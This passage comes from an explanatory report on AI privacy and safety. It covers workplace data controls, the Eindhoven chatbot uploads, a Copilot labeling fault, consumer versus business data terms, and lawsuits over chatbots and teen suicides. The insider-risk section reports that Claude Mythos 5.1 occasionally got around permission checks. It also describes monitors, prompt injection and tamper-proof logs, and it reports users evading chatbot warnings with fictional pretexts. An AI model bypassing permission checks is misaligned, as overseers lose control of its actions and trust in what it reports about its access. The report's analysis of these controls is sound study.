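| DLP | Movement of labeled or recognizable data | Matches that a rule allows with a warning | Unlabeled data it doesn't recognize, and systems it doesn't cover |
| Audit log | Nothing directly, though it may deter people | Who used what, and when | Harm that has already happened |
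| Retention settings | Later theft of deleted conversations | Nothing | Copies kept elsewhere |

No control in the table checks whether an answer is right. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, Priya may pass bad advice to Mr. Novak even though every setting worked.

### One contract, three outcomes

When the settings are correct, the identity service confirms who Priya is, her role lets her open the contract, and the assistant finds it. If a DLP rule covers the contract's label, the assistant tells her it can't disclose the contents, and she has to read the contract herself. If the firm lets the assistant process client contracts, she gets her summary, though DLP might still stop her from emailing it to an outside address. Either way, the log can show that she asked about the file.

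The summary is also a new document containing some of the same personal data. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish seven states of information in an AI system, including retrieved, generated and remembered. They note that each change of state raises new questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. If the software doesn't copy the contract's label to the summary, a rule based on the label won't protect it. Deleting the contract when Mr. Novak leaves the firm won't delete the summary.

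Suppose someone once moved the contract to a folder that all 400 employees can open, although only six of them work with Mr. Novak. This may have done no harm for years, because nobody else knew the file was there. An assistant removes that accidental protection, because a temporary worker who asks it which clients have health problems could get Mr. Novak's name without looking for the folder. The worker's login is valid, the permissions allow the search, and the log entry looks like ordinary work.

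A safer model would probably not help much here, because it cannot detect that the folder's permissions are a mistake. A label on the contract would help if the DLP rule covers it, and so would disconnecting the folder from the assistant. But the firm also needs to correct the permissions, since any employee could still open the file directly.

In the third case, the firm's assistant refuses to summarize the contract, and Priya has a meeting in ten minutes. She photographs her screen and uploads the picture to a chatbot through a personal account on her phone. The firm's single sign-on, roles and logs don't apply to that account. DLP software might have stopped an upload from her work laptop, but it can't monitor her personal phone. If she later resigns, the firm can close her work account, but the conversation stays in her personal one. The chatbot provider's consumer terms govern how long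 the provider keeps the text and whether it may train on it.

This can be a data leak even if no criminal ever sees the contract. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* explains that entering personal data into a chatbot gives the company behind it unauthorized access, which may be a breach under EU data protection law. The stored copy can also matter in court. The law firm CMS's *One prompt can cost you privilege* describes a Dutch criminal case in which investigators found that a suspect had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. When considering legal privilege, the judge noted that such a system stores both the user's input and its own output.

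### The Eindhoven uploads

The Dutch municipality of Eindhoven discovered uploads like Priya's on a large scale. An analysis of traffic from September 23 to October 23, 2025, found many files containing personal data about residents and employees being sent to public AI websites. According to Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*, a council letter mentioned youth care records, internal reports and CVs, mainly from social services. The municipality reported the leak to the Dutch Data Protection Authority on October 23. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes it to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

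Eindhoven could not determine how much its staff had uploaded before those 30 days, so it could not inform the affected people individually. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, points out in *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), a report on municipal officials who misuse personal data, that victims who hear nothing about a leak don't know what happened to their data or what they can do about the consequences. Better logs might have let the municipality warn the families whose files were involved, though they would not have stopped the uploads.

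The authority had already intensified its supervision of Eindhoven in March 2023, and its 2024 letter, *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht*, lists data leaks among the five indicators the authority was following. Two and a half years of closer supervision did not prevent the uploads. A regulator can examine a city's procedures, but it isn't present when a social worker opens a free chatbot to summarize a long report.

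After the discovery, Eindhoven blocked public AI sites such as ChatGPT and allowed only Copilot, inside the municipality's own secured environment. It also tightened monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. The block stops the easiest kind of upload, but employees can still upload files from a personal phone. Giving them an approved assistant may prevent more uploads. The municipality acknowledged that they had been using AI to improve their work, and they would presumably want to continue.

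Other Dutch employers have the same problem. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reported that 55% of municipal employees used AI tools at work and that 90% of municipalities worried about leaks or poor data security. The technology magazine Computable describes an employee at a telecom company who entered a file containing customers' addresses into a chatbot. The Dutch authority found that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. If Priya's firm sets its approved assistant so strictly that it blocks every client contract, it may therefore push some of the work into accounts it can't see.

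### When Copilot ignored the labels

Approved assistants can fail too. On January 21, 2026, Microsoft customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled Confidential, even though they had data loss prevention rules against it. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders regardless of their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. A fix was reaching customers by February 10, nearly three weeks after the first reports.

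In terms of the formula above, Copilot's software failed to subtract the blocked files in those two folders. Other software passed the model text that it should never have received, so the failure could happen without the model violating any instruction. Ordinary program code is usually more predictable than a language model, so it is a good place for strict limits. But one mistake in that code can disable a rule for many customers at once, even while each customer's settings page can still look correct.

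Customers could also fail to notice the fault. It affected Office365ITPros' own Microsoft account, although the site specializes in this software, and its author learned of the problem from a reader's comment. The successful Project Bunny test was run after Microsoft had repaired the account. A customer can run this kind of test in a few minutes by labeling an invented message and asking the assistant about it. Each folder has to be tested separately, because a test that covered only the inbox would have passed throughout January.

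Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. Drafts and sent messages normally belong to the person asking, so the fault was much less serious than showing one user's email to a stranger would have been. But the customers' rule limited what Copilot could process, whoever was asking. A law firm, for example, might have promised a client to keep certain correspondence out of AI tools. Copilot could also turn a confidential email into an unlabeled summary, which the user might share without thinking about its source.

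Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the time, which gives an idea of how many people depend on such rules, but not of how many the fault affected. A company could try to find out what happened to its own data. WFMD, a US radio station that published advice about the fault, suggested checking audit logs for labeled emails that Copilot had opened or summarized. The log did nothing to prevent the failure, but it was useful afterward if the company had turned it on and kept the records long enough.

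### Whom the controls protect

These controls mainly serve the employer by protecting its secrets, helping it meet its legal duties and giving it evidence if something goes wrong. They also benefit clients like Mr. Novak, who wants his bank details to stay inside the firm. But he doesn't choose the settings and can't check the log to see who has asked about him.

A log of Priya's work may protect her if someone wrongly accuses her of leaking the contract, but it may also let her employer see things she didn't mean to share. Suppose she asks the work assistant how to make a complaint about her manager, or tells it that she has panic attacks before client meetings. An administrator or investigator may be able to read that conversation, depending on the product and the firm's settings, whereas her employer would normally have no access to it if she had used a personal account.

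A company can reduce this intrusion by logging which files the assistant opened without keeping the full text of every conversation. In the Novak case, that would probably be enough to tell the client which of his documents were involved. But it would not show what Priya had pasted in herself, and the whole problem in Eindhoven was pasted or uploaded material. So a log that better protects employees' privacy may be less useful to the people whose data those employees leak.

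The controls do even less about the assistant's advice. DLP might detect a bank account number in Priya's message about panic attacks, but it has no rule for checking whether the reply was kind or medically sound. The quality of the answer depends on the model, its system prompt and any filters the provider or employer has added for such conversations. If Priya knows her employer keeps a record, she may not ask at all.

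### Treating the model as an insider

Security teams use "insider risk" to mean harm from people who already have legitimate access, whether they steal data, make a mistake or have their account taken over. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should think about advanced AI models in the same way. He begins by noting that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights. Even so, companies are giving models access to sensitive data and letting them take important actions.

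Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, as an agent does in a successful prompt injection. This argument doesn't assume that models are malicious. It implies that the controls on what a model can access and do should be outside the model, where it can't change them. Nadella traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

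The concern is realistic, since Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally got around permission checks while working for Anthropic's staff. A company that relied on what the model reported about its permissions would probably have missed this.

In his essay, Nadella wants companies to have a second model monitor the first and to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but he considers neither sufficient. The written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced the action, and the monitoring model is as hard to inspect as the one it monitors. He therefore also calls for human-readable records that the model can't tamper with, continuous testing that includes failures and attacks, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model in the middle of a task.

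In practice, an agent would need its own identity. If Priya's agent works under her login, it's hard to tell from the log which of them opened a file, and the agent gets all of her permissions even when its only task is to schedule meetings. According to Neely (2026) in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella said in Sydney in November that every agent and model should have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely compares the agent to a brilliant bank analyst, whose skill doesn't give them authority to sign for the bank's money.

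Logs for agents also need more detail than a list of logins. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that connects the source data to the agent's recommendation, the decision and the resulting action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. If Mr. Novak's bank details changed overnight, an investigator could use this record to see whether the error began in an email, in the model's reading of it or in a later step. Sohail and Haider describe an existing system, Open Agent Passport, that checks each action an agent tries to take against written rules before the action runs, and produces a signed record of the check. In testing with restrictive rules, every attempt to manipulate the agent into a forbidden action failed.

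The comparison with human insiders works less well for deterrence. An employee who knows about the audit log may behave better for fear of dismissal or prosecution, but we can't assume a model will respond the same way. An agent can also change hundreds of records before anyone reads the first log entry. For agents, limits that apply before an action therefore matter more than logs that people review the next day. Even those limits miss some errors, such as the two changes to the wrong record in Sohail and Haider's trials.

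Nadella also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Microsoft sells identity, DLP and logging software as well as AI models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and he advises customers not to rely on any model provider's assurances. But he says only that no single model should control both a system's behavior and the evidence about it, not that the model and the controls on it should come from different companies. In the Copilot case, Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the rule that was supposed to restrain it, and customers had to wait for Microsoft to find and repair the fault.

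Nadella's last principle is that companies should promptly tell affected people about failures and publish which controls failed, why, and how to prevent the same failure from happening again. Eight months earlier, Office365ITPros had asked Microsoft for such a report on the Copilot fault, including whether the error had always been in the software or came from a later change.

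## Is a consumer's data less protected than a company's?

When Priya uploaded Mr. Novak's contract to her personal chatbot account, the text came under different terms from those that cover her employer's assistant, even though both may run on the same model. AI providers generally promise business customers not to train future models on their conversations unless the customer agrees, but most make no such promise to individuals who keep the default settings.

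Sometimes the protection depends only on which account a person uses. Microsoft applies what it calls enterprise data protection to Copilot Chat whenever someone signs in with a work or school account, but the consumer terms apply if the same person signs in with a personal email address.

### The terms side by side

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI says it may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, while organizations have to opt in. Paying for a personal account doesn't change this. Data sharing is on by default for Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*

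Anthropic didn't train its models on consumer chats until it changed its policy in 2025. Loizos (2025) called the change "a massive update" in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Anthropic told existing users about it in a pop-up window, and after October 8 they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

Google trains its models on what people type into Gemini while a setting called Keep activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026.

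Microsoft moved in the opposite direction with an updated Copilot app for consumers, released in August 2026. The company says it doesn't train foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind such products) on the app's prompts, responses or files. People who use the older app are still under terms that allow training by default.

The table compares the terms in late 2026.

| | Consumer plans | Business plans and API |
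|---|---|---|
| Do chats train models by default? | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: yes. Microsoft: no in the updated app, yes in the older one | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft: no. Google: separate terms for work accounts |
| How long does the provider keep them? | OpenAI: until the user deletes them. Anthropic: the same, plus up to 5 years for de-identified training copies. Google: 18 months, unless the user changes it. Microsoft: 18 months in the older app | OpenAI: the customer decides on some plans; 30 days on the API. Anthropic: the customer decides for saved chats; up to 30 days on the API. Microsoft: the customer's retention policy applies |
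| Who may read them? | OpenAI: authorized staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and training. Google: reviewers, for quality and safety. Microsoft: reviewers, in the older app | OpenAI: a small group of staff, for specific reasons. Anthropic: a small group of approved reviewers, for Fable and Mythos data held under its 30-day rule. Microsoft: uses data only as the customer instructs |
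| What can remain after deletion? | OpenAI: de-identified copies, and records it needs for security or legal reasons. Anthropic: flagged chats, for up to 2 years. Google: chats that reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years | OpenAI: API records it needs for legal reasons or to prevent harm. Anthropic: flagged chats, for up to 2 years |
| What does the provider owe after a breach? | Any notice that the law requires | Notice to the customer where the law requires it, plus anything the contract adds |

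The two figures for OpenAI's API and staff access come from ConductAtlas, which publishes AI-written summaries of company terms, so they are less certain than the rest.

Deletion usually works as people expect, but some data survives it. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer, and the reviewer's copy stays even if the user later deletes their history. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days and won't use it to train future models, but its *How long do you store my data?* explains that the data remains in models already trained.

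If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat for breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers.

Terms also vary among businesses. OpenAI lets Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers decide how long it keeps their data, but its January 2026 list of commitments doesn't extend this to ChatGPT Business. Zero data retention is harder to get. Anthropic has to approve each customer, and its *API and data retention* excludes every consumer plan and the ordinary chat apps for Team and Enterprise. A bank could therefore have zero retention for software it builds on the API but not for its employees' chats with Claude in the app.

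The breach row depends more on law than on the provider. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how to use personal data must tell the people affected when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. A company that only handles data for a customer must tell that customer without undue delay, and the customer is then responsible for any notice to individuals. In the United States, state breach laws usually cover specific items, such as identity numbers and bank details, so a leaked conversation about a divorce might not trigger them. A large business can negotiate for more, such as a fixed deadline for notice or a right to inspect the provider's security.

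### Why the default matters more than the setting

A consumer who turns training off gets much the same promise as a business, but most people never change a default, especially when it affects something they can't see, such as where their data goes. The main evidence for this comes from research on defaults in general. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) relies on that research and gives no figure for how many chatbot users opt out.

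ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025. They would have the same choice whether the setting was on or off by default, but if, hypothetically, only one in ten ever changed it, 630 million people would contribute their chats with a default of "on" and 70 million with a default of "off".

The wording of a setting can also influence what people choose. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone," which King and colleagues describe as a way of making users feel guilty about turning it off. That may be a little harsh, since training on chats probably does improve the model. But a label such as "Let OpenAI train on my conversations" would tell people more about what they are agreeing to.

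Opting out of training late protects less of a person's data. OpenAI stops training on new conversations but doesn't promise to withdraw old ones. Anthropic goes further and also keeps earlier chats out of future training. ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora have separate settings, so someone who opts out in ChatGPT may still contribute data through Sora unless they use OpenAI's privacy portal.

Google users who opt out also lose some features. When Keep activity is off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, or carry out tasks in a remote browser. A person who wants Gemini's help with their Gmail therefore has to let Google train on their chats. Google trains on voice recordings and Gemini Live video only if the user turns on a separate setting, so it could also ask before training on chats.

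Even a consumer who carefully reads what a company says about their data can be misinformed. In an earlier version of its FAQ for the older Copilot app, Microsoft promised that opting out would cover past, present and future conversations, and that it would never train on uploaded files. In the later version, opting out covers only future conversations, and Microsoft includes files among the data it may use. On a marketing page dated March 12, Microsoft (2026) told customers that Copilot didn't train on their chats unless they explicitly opted in, so someone who read only that page would have had no reason to look for an opt-out setting.

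### What the Stanford researchers found

King and colleagues at Stanford University have made the most systematic comparison of these policies. They chose six US developers that, by some estimates, have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each one, they started with the main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account to collect any further documents that a new user would see. This produced 28 documents, most of them as they stood in May 2025.

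The researchers then labeled each passage by hand, using categories based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act. A second team member checked each person's labels. The team chose not to use language models for this because of the risk of invented or inaccurate answers.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while typically exempting business data. They called this a "two-tiered system." They also found that every company seemed to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

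The evidence that companies train on chats is weaker for some than for others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention it, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Google and Meta said only that they could use conversations this way. The researchers treated such statements as a yes unless the company explicitly ruled training out. That is sensible when someone wants to know what they have agreed to, but it doesn't prove that a company trained on any particular chat.

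Part of the finding is also out of date, since Microsoft's updated app no longer fits it. The researchers describe the better tier as the one for "paying customers", which is too simple. The tiers separate individuals from organizations, so a person who pays for ChatGPT Pro is still in the weaker tier.

A form might record that someone has HIV, but a conversation could also reveal that they got it from injecting drugs. Of the six companies in the study, only Microsoft said in its policies that it tried to remove details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. This helps, but what people say about themselves can identify them even without their names. The study cites a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they regularly saw identifying information, and reporters identified at least one person from the material.

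Children's chats raise the same problem, and children's consent is less meaningful. At the time of the study, Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Google included teenagers only if they opted in. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18 but didn't check ages at sign-up. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed users from age 13 and stated no training exception for minors, so King and colleagues concluded that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

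To find all this out for OpenAI alone, trained researchers had to read six documents, including four FAQ pages. An employer can pay a lawyer to do that once for thousands of staff, but each consumer would have to do it themselves.

### A court order and a share button

In 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order reportedly did not cover Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI added a note to its page on training data warning that "recent legal developments", probably meaning the order, might affect how long it kept data from certain services.

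If the reports are right, whether OpenAI kept a deleted chat depended on the customer's type of plan. Keeping the chats didn't break OpenAI's promise to delete them within 30 days, because the promise has an exception for legal reasons. Still, someone on a consumer plan who had deleted a conversation about an illness had good reason to think it would soon be gone. Zero data retention protects customers better in this situation, because a court can't order a company to preserve a record that it never stored.

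The other case involved a feature for sharing chats. King and colleagues report that when ChatGPT users shared a conversation, OpenAI put it on the web where search engines could index it. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon also made shared Nova chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed. Removing the name may not help much if the chat is a draft résumé or a complaint about a named manager, because the text could still identify the user.

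It is less clear that the plan mattered here, since the users had chosen to share. They probably misjudged who would see what they shared, because sending a link to a friend feels very different from publishing a page. Businesses have an additional safeguard against this mistake. OpenAI lets organizations control which features their members can use, so one administrator may be able to restrict sharing for a whole company.

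### Why businesses get better terms

Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference. A bank that wants 10,000 accounts can refuse to sign until it gets the terms it wants, because a rival provider would gladly take its business. An individual who dislikes the terms can only leave, which has little effect on the company. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up let users choose whether to allow training on their data, but they couldn't negotiate other terms, such as how long Anthropic would keep it.

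Businesses also have legal duties to other people. Priya's firm has to protect Mr. Novak's data, so it can't simply let a provider reuse his contract for the provider's own purposes. It needs a supplier that follows its instructions, and Microsoft promises business customers that it will. A US clinic can sign an agreement with Anthropic that lets the clinic process patient records through the API under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but the agreement doesn't cover consumer plans. A patient's symptoms can therefore have stronger legal protection when the clinic enters them than when the patient types them into a chatbot at home.

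Some consumers get AI products partly in exchange for their data. Microsoft may show ads in Copilot to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and it may use their chat history and saved memories to personalize those ads, though users can turn the personalization off. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads, and OpenAI says it doesn't share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

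But OpenAI also trains on its paying subscribers' chats by default, so the cost of a free service can't be the whole explanation. Conversations are valuable in themselves. King and colleagues note that developers have already collected most of the English text they can get from the public web, which gives them a strong reason to collect more from their own users. Businesses have data that would be at least as useful, but they are better able to refuse.

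Consumers also have no administrator to choose settings for them. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* explains that an owner of a Claude Enterprise workspace can set one retention period for the whole organization, which protects even employees who have never opened the settings page.

### The companies' case for training on chats

OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate, better at solving users' problems and safer, and that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Microsoft argued in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that consumer conversations are more varied than its other data and could help its models learn colloquial phrases and local references. It also promised to make opting out simple.

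These benefits are plausible, and some go to the users themselves. Someone who writes in a regional dialect may get better answers because earlier users of that dialect contributed their chats. If companies had to ask permission first, they would get less data, and the people who agreed might not be typical users.

Still, this argument supports collecting the data but doesn't explain why a consumer's silence should count as agreement when a company's doesn't. Businesses also want accurate models, yet OpenAI asks them to opt in. Microsoft's policy change suggests that a large provider can manage without training foundation models on consumer chats, though Microsoft has plenty of other data and its promise doesn't cover every kind of model. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require companies to ask everyone first.

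### What consumers can do

The simplest protection is a temporary chat. OpenAI doesn't train on these but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps them for 72 hours. Anthropic doesn't train on its version, called incognito chats, even if the user has otherwise allowed training.

Temporary chats are not fully private. Google's human reviewers may still look at a temporary Gemini chat to protect the company, its users or the public. ChatGPT can use memories from earlier conversations in a temporary chat if the user leaves personalization on, and if the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that may be used for training. When a Gemini user sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their chats, even if they have turned Keep activity off. Google may use those chats for training and keep them for up to three years.

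Data protection law gives consumers some rights that don't depend on the company's goodwill. California residents can ask a company what data it has collected about them, have it corrected or deleted, and limit some uses of sensitive information. People in the EU can object to certain uses of their data. But Google relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for improving its models with Gemini chats, so it doesn't have to get consent first. Users who don't want their chats used this way have to know about the training and object to it.

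The protection of a person's data can depend as much on where they live as on the plan they choose. Microsoft's older Copilot app doesn't train on chats from users in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China. Microsoft says it will expand training gradually to make sure it complies with local privacy laws.

All these measures work best for someone who acts before typing anything sensitive. OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. This advice is reasonable for a bank password, but someone who wants help understanding a cancer diagnosis has to disclose it.

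### How large the gap is

Consumers are less protected than businesses from what the provider itself may do with their conversations. The gap is largest for people who never open their settings, who are probably the majority. A ChatGPT or Claude user can close much of it in a few minutes by turning off training and deleting old chats. But they still can't get zero data retention or a negotiated contract, and courts may be able to obtain their deleted chats more easily than a business's.

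The gap at Microsoft has been much smaller since August 2026, at least for training. The gap also matters less for a small firm on a basic business plan, because the firm gets the promise about training but few of the controls that a bank can negotiate.

A personal account with training turned off is probably still the more private choice for an employee's own secrets, such as Priya's panic attacks. Under Anthropic's business terms, transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, can be kept for six years by default so that the employer can inspect them.

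## Are consumers less protected from harmful responses?

A personal account may keep Priya's panic attacks out of her employer's records, but it doesn't determine whether the chatbot answers her well. Although consumers usually get weaker privacy protection, the developer's own consumer app may be one of the safer ways to use a model where harmful responses are concerned.

Claude Fable 5.1 handled 94% of Anthropic's simulated self-harm conversations appropriately with the claude.ai system prompt and 60% without it. Many people who use apps built on the API are also consumers, so protection may differ more between the model developer's own app and other companies' apps on the same model than between consumers and other users.

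### The same model in another company's app

Suppose Leila uses a fitness app that runs on Fable 5.1. She uploads a photo of herself and asks whether she looks healthy. Anthropic found that this model was more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health based on their body shape or size. When users described restricting their food, it also tended to calculate figures such as calories, mostly to persuade them to eat more. The claude.ai system prompt reduced both behaviors, but Leila's app doesn't have that prompt. Its maker might tell the model to give calorie figures, since most customers want them.

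The gap also appeared in tests on child safety. In some long conversations on the API, the model gave specifics about how groomers operate after the user offered an academic or protective reason for asking. Anthropic says that literature on protecting children contains the same level of detail, so the answers wouldn't give an offender much extra help. The claude.ai prompt strongly reduced the problem. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that serve minors to add safeguards, but it only encourages API developers in general to use protective system prompts.

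The table shows what typically changes when another company builds the product.

| Protection | Developer's own app | Another company's app |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in responses | Come with the model | Come with the model, unless the company switches to a different one |
| Safety instructions | The developer writes them and can revise them when it finds a fault | The other company has to write its own |
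| Age rule | The developer sets it | The other company chooses its audience, within the developer's policies |
| Help for a user at risk | The developer knows which account is involved | The developer may see only the other company's account |
| Last resort | The developer closes one account | The developer cuts off the whole company |

Another company's app can be safer than the model developer's own. A crisis charity, for example, could write better instructions than Anthropic's and have trained counselors ready to take over. A developer's own app can also fail badly, as many families suing OpenAI say ChatGPT did.

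### What a product can do about distress

Developers can train the model to recognize distress, or use a separate classifier to score messages for signs of self-harm. The company then has to decide how the product should respond, and some responses do much more harm than others when the detector is wrong.

The mildest option is a referral to a helpline, a professional or a trusted friend. Anthropic trains every Claude model to make such referrals when appropriate, and its reviewers look at how the model makes them. The 5.1 model was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and it didn't promise that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services. Someone who relied on such a promise might never call again if the police then arrived.

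Referrals and careful wording seem to do other users little harm. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, compared with none on the bare API. The people it refused might include a nurse or a grieving parent.

A product can also route the conversation to a different model, as misuse filters do. Anthropic's results suggest that this would help less than good instructions, at least among its recent models, because the claude.ai prompt raised their self-harm scores by more than the models differed from one another without it. Routing could help more in products that normally run an older or weaker model. However, a sudden change of tone might unsettle someone who is already upset.

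False alarms become a serious problem with the most drastic options, which are to end the conversation or to alert someone, such as a parent or the emergency services. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find about 1.1 million people at risk and raise about 8 million false alarms every week.

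Showing a helpline number to 8 million people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but no emergency service could visit them all. A company that wants to send alerts therefore needs either a much stricter detector, which misses more people, or staff who read the flagged conversations first. Staff review takes some privacy away from users in distress when they are disclosing the most.

### The Raine case

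The best-known dispute over these choices concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26. They allege that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it validated his thoughts, gave him detailed information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025).

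The suit also concerns the systems around the model. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also says that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

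OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on November 25, 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that he had gotten around warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a fictional character.

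The two accounts conflict about blame, but the chatbot could have referred Raine to help more than 100 times and still carried on the conversation, as the family complains. If it made that many referrals, it must have detected the danger often. The number of referrals is therefore little evidence of whether a safeguard worked. Later referrals might even be evidence that earlier ones had failed and the product should have tried something else.

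It is less clear what OpenAI should have done. The comparison with copyright shows that it could block a conversation, but not that blocking would have been best. Someone who can't get a song's lyrics loses very little, whereas a suicidal person whose chatbot suddenly stops replying may feel abandoned or turn to a worse source. A product can, however, refuse to discuss suicide methods and keep talking to the person. Even that is harder to justify when the question is about a fictional character, because novelists ask about suicide too. But a novelist can work around a missing detail, so refusing to discuss methods with anyone seems reasonable here.

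The suit is pending, so the family's claims remain allegations. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases.

### Age limits and age estimates

Many of the hardest cases involve children, and the simplest safeguard is a minimum age. Claude.ai is only for adults, and ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. But if a company only asks for a date of birth, a child can enter a false one.

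Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, partly over this issue. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while some of its guardrails are easy to get around. The states say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped create a false appearance of safety. They also allege that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent and didn't take appropriate steps to find out which users were children. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't represent eight independent investigations.

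A company can check ages by asking for an identity document, which is fairly reliable but means collecting sensitive records from everyone. Or it can estimate a user's age from signs such as their writing, their questions or a photo of their face. Estimation is easier on users, but some minors will be classed as adults and some adults as minors.

Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. An estimator that recognizes 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would produce these results:

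| | Under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the restricted version | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Gets the adult version | 10,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the people on the restricted version would be adults. If the company lets them prove their age with a passport or driver's license, it could end up holding 45,000 identity documents that thieves might target. 10,000 minors would still have the adult version. Making the estimator stricter would reduce that number but restrict more adults.

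How much users lose also depends on what the restricted version does. If it only refuses sexual role-play and responds more cautiously to distress, an adult who is placed in it by mistake loses little. Users would lose more under a complete ban, such as the ban on companion chatbots for minors in a bill that two US senators announced in October 2025. Such a ban would protect a lonely teenager from a manipulative chatbot, but also take away a harmless one that the teenager liked.

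### What parents can see

Parental controls give a parent roughly the role that an administrator has at work. After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced plans to let parents monitor their children's use of ChatGPT. It also planned to make its newer model, GPT-5, offer crisis resources more readily.

A case from the following spring suggests that serious failures can still happen. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, made dark statements about life, and romanticized death. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he allegedly told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. About a month later, according to the suit, it helped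 him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

None of this is proven either. If it is accurate, the improvements OpenAI announced after Raine's death did not prevent a similar failure eight months later, and the chatbot failed to recognize or act on a very clear sign of danger in the request about the posts.

Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023, mainly for schoolwork. He must have been between 11 and 13 at the time, so he may have been under the minimum age. His father said the family had felt he was totally safe. Parents who aren't worried have no reason to look for a monitoring tool. Opt-out privacy settings have the same weakness. A control that is on by default for every account the company believes belongs to a child would reach more families, though its reach would depend on how reliably the company can identify children.

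Parental monitoring also reduces the child's privacy. A teenager may want to ask about being gay, or about a parent who hits them, without a parent reading the conversation. Alerts limited to signs of serious danger intrude less than full transcripts, but they depend on the same imperfect detectors.

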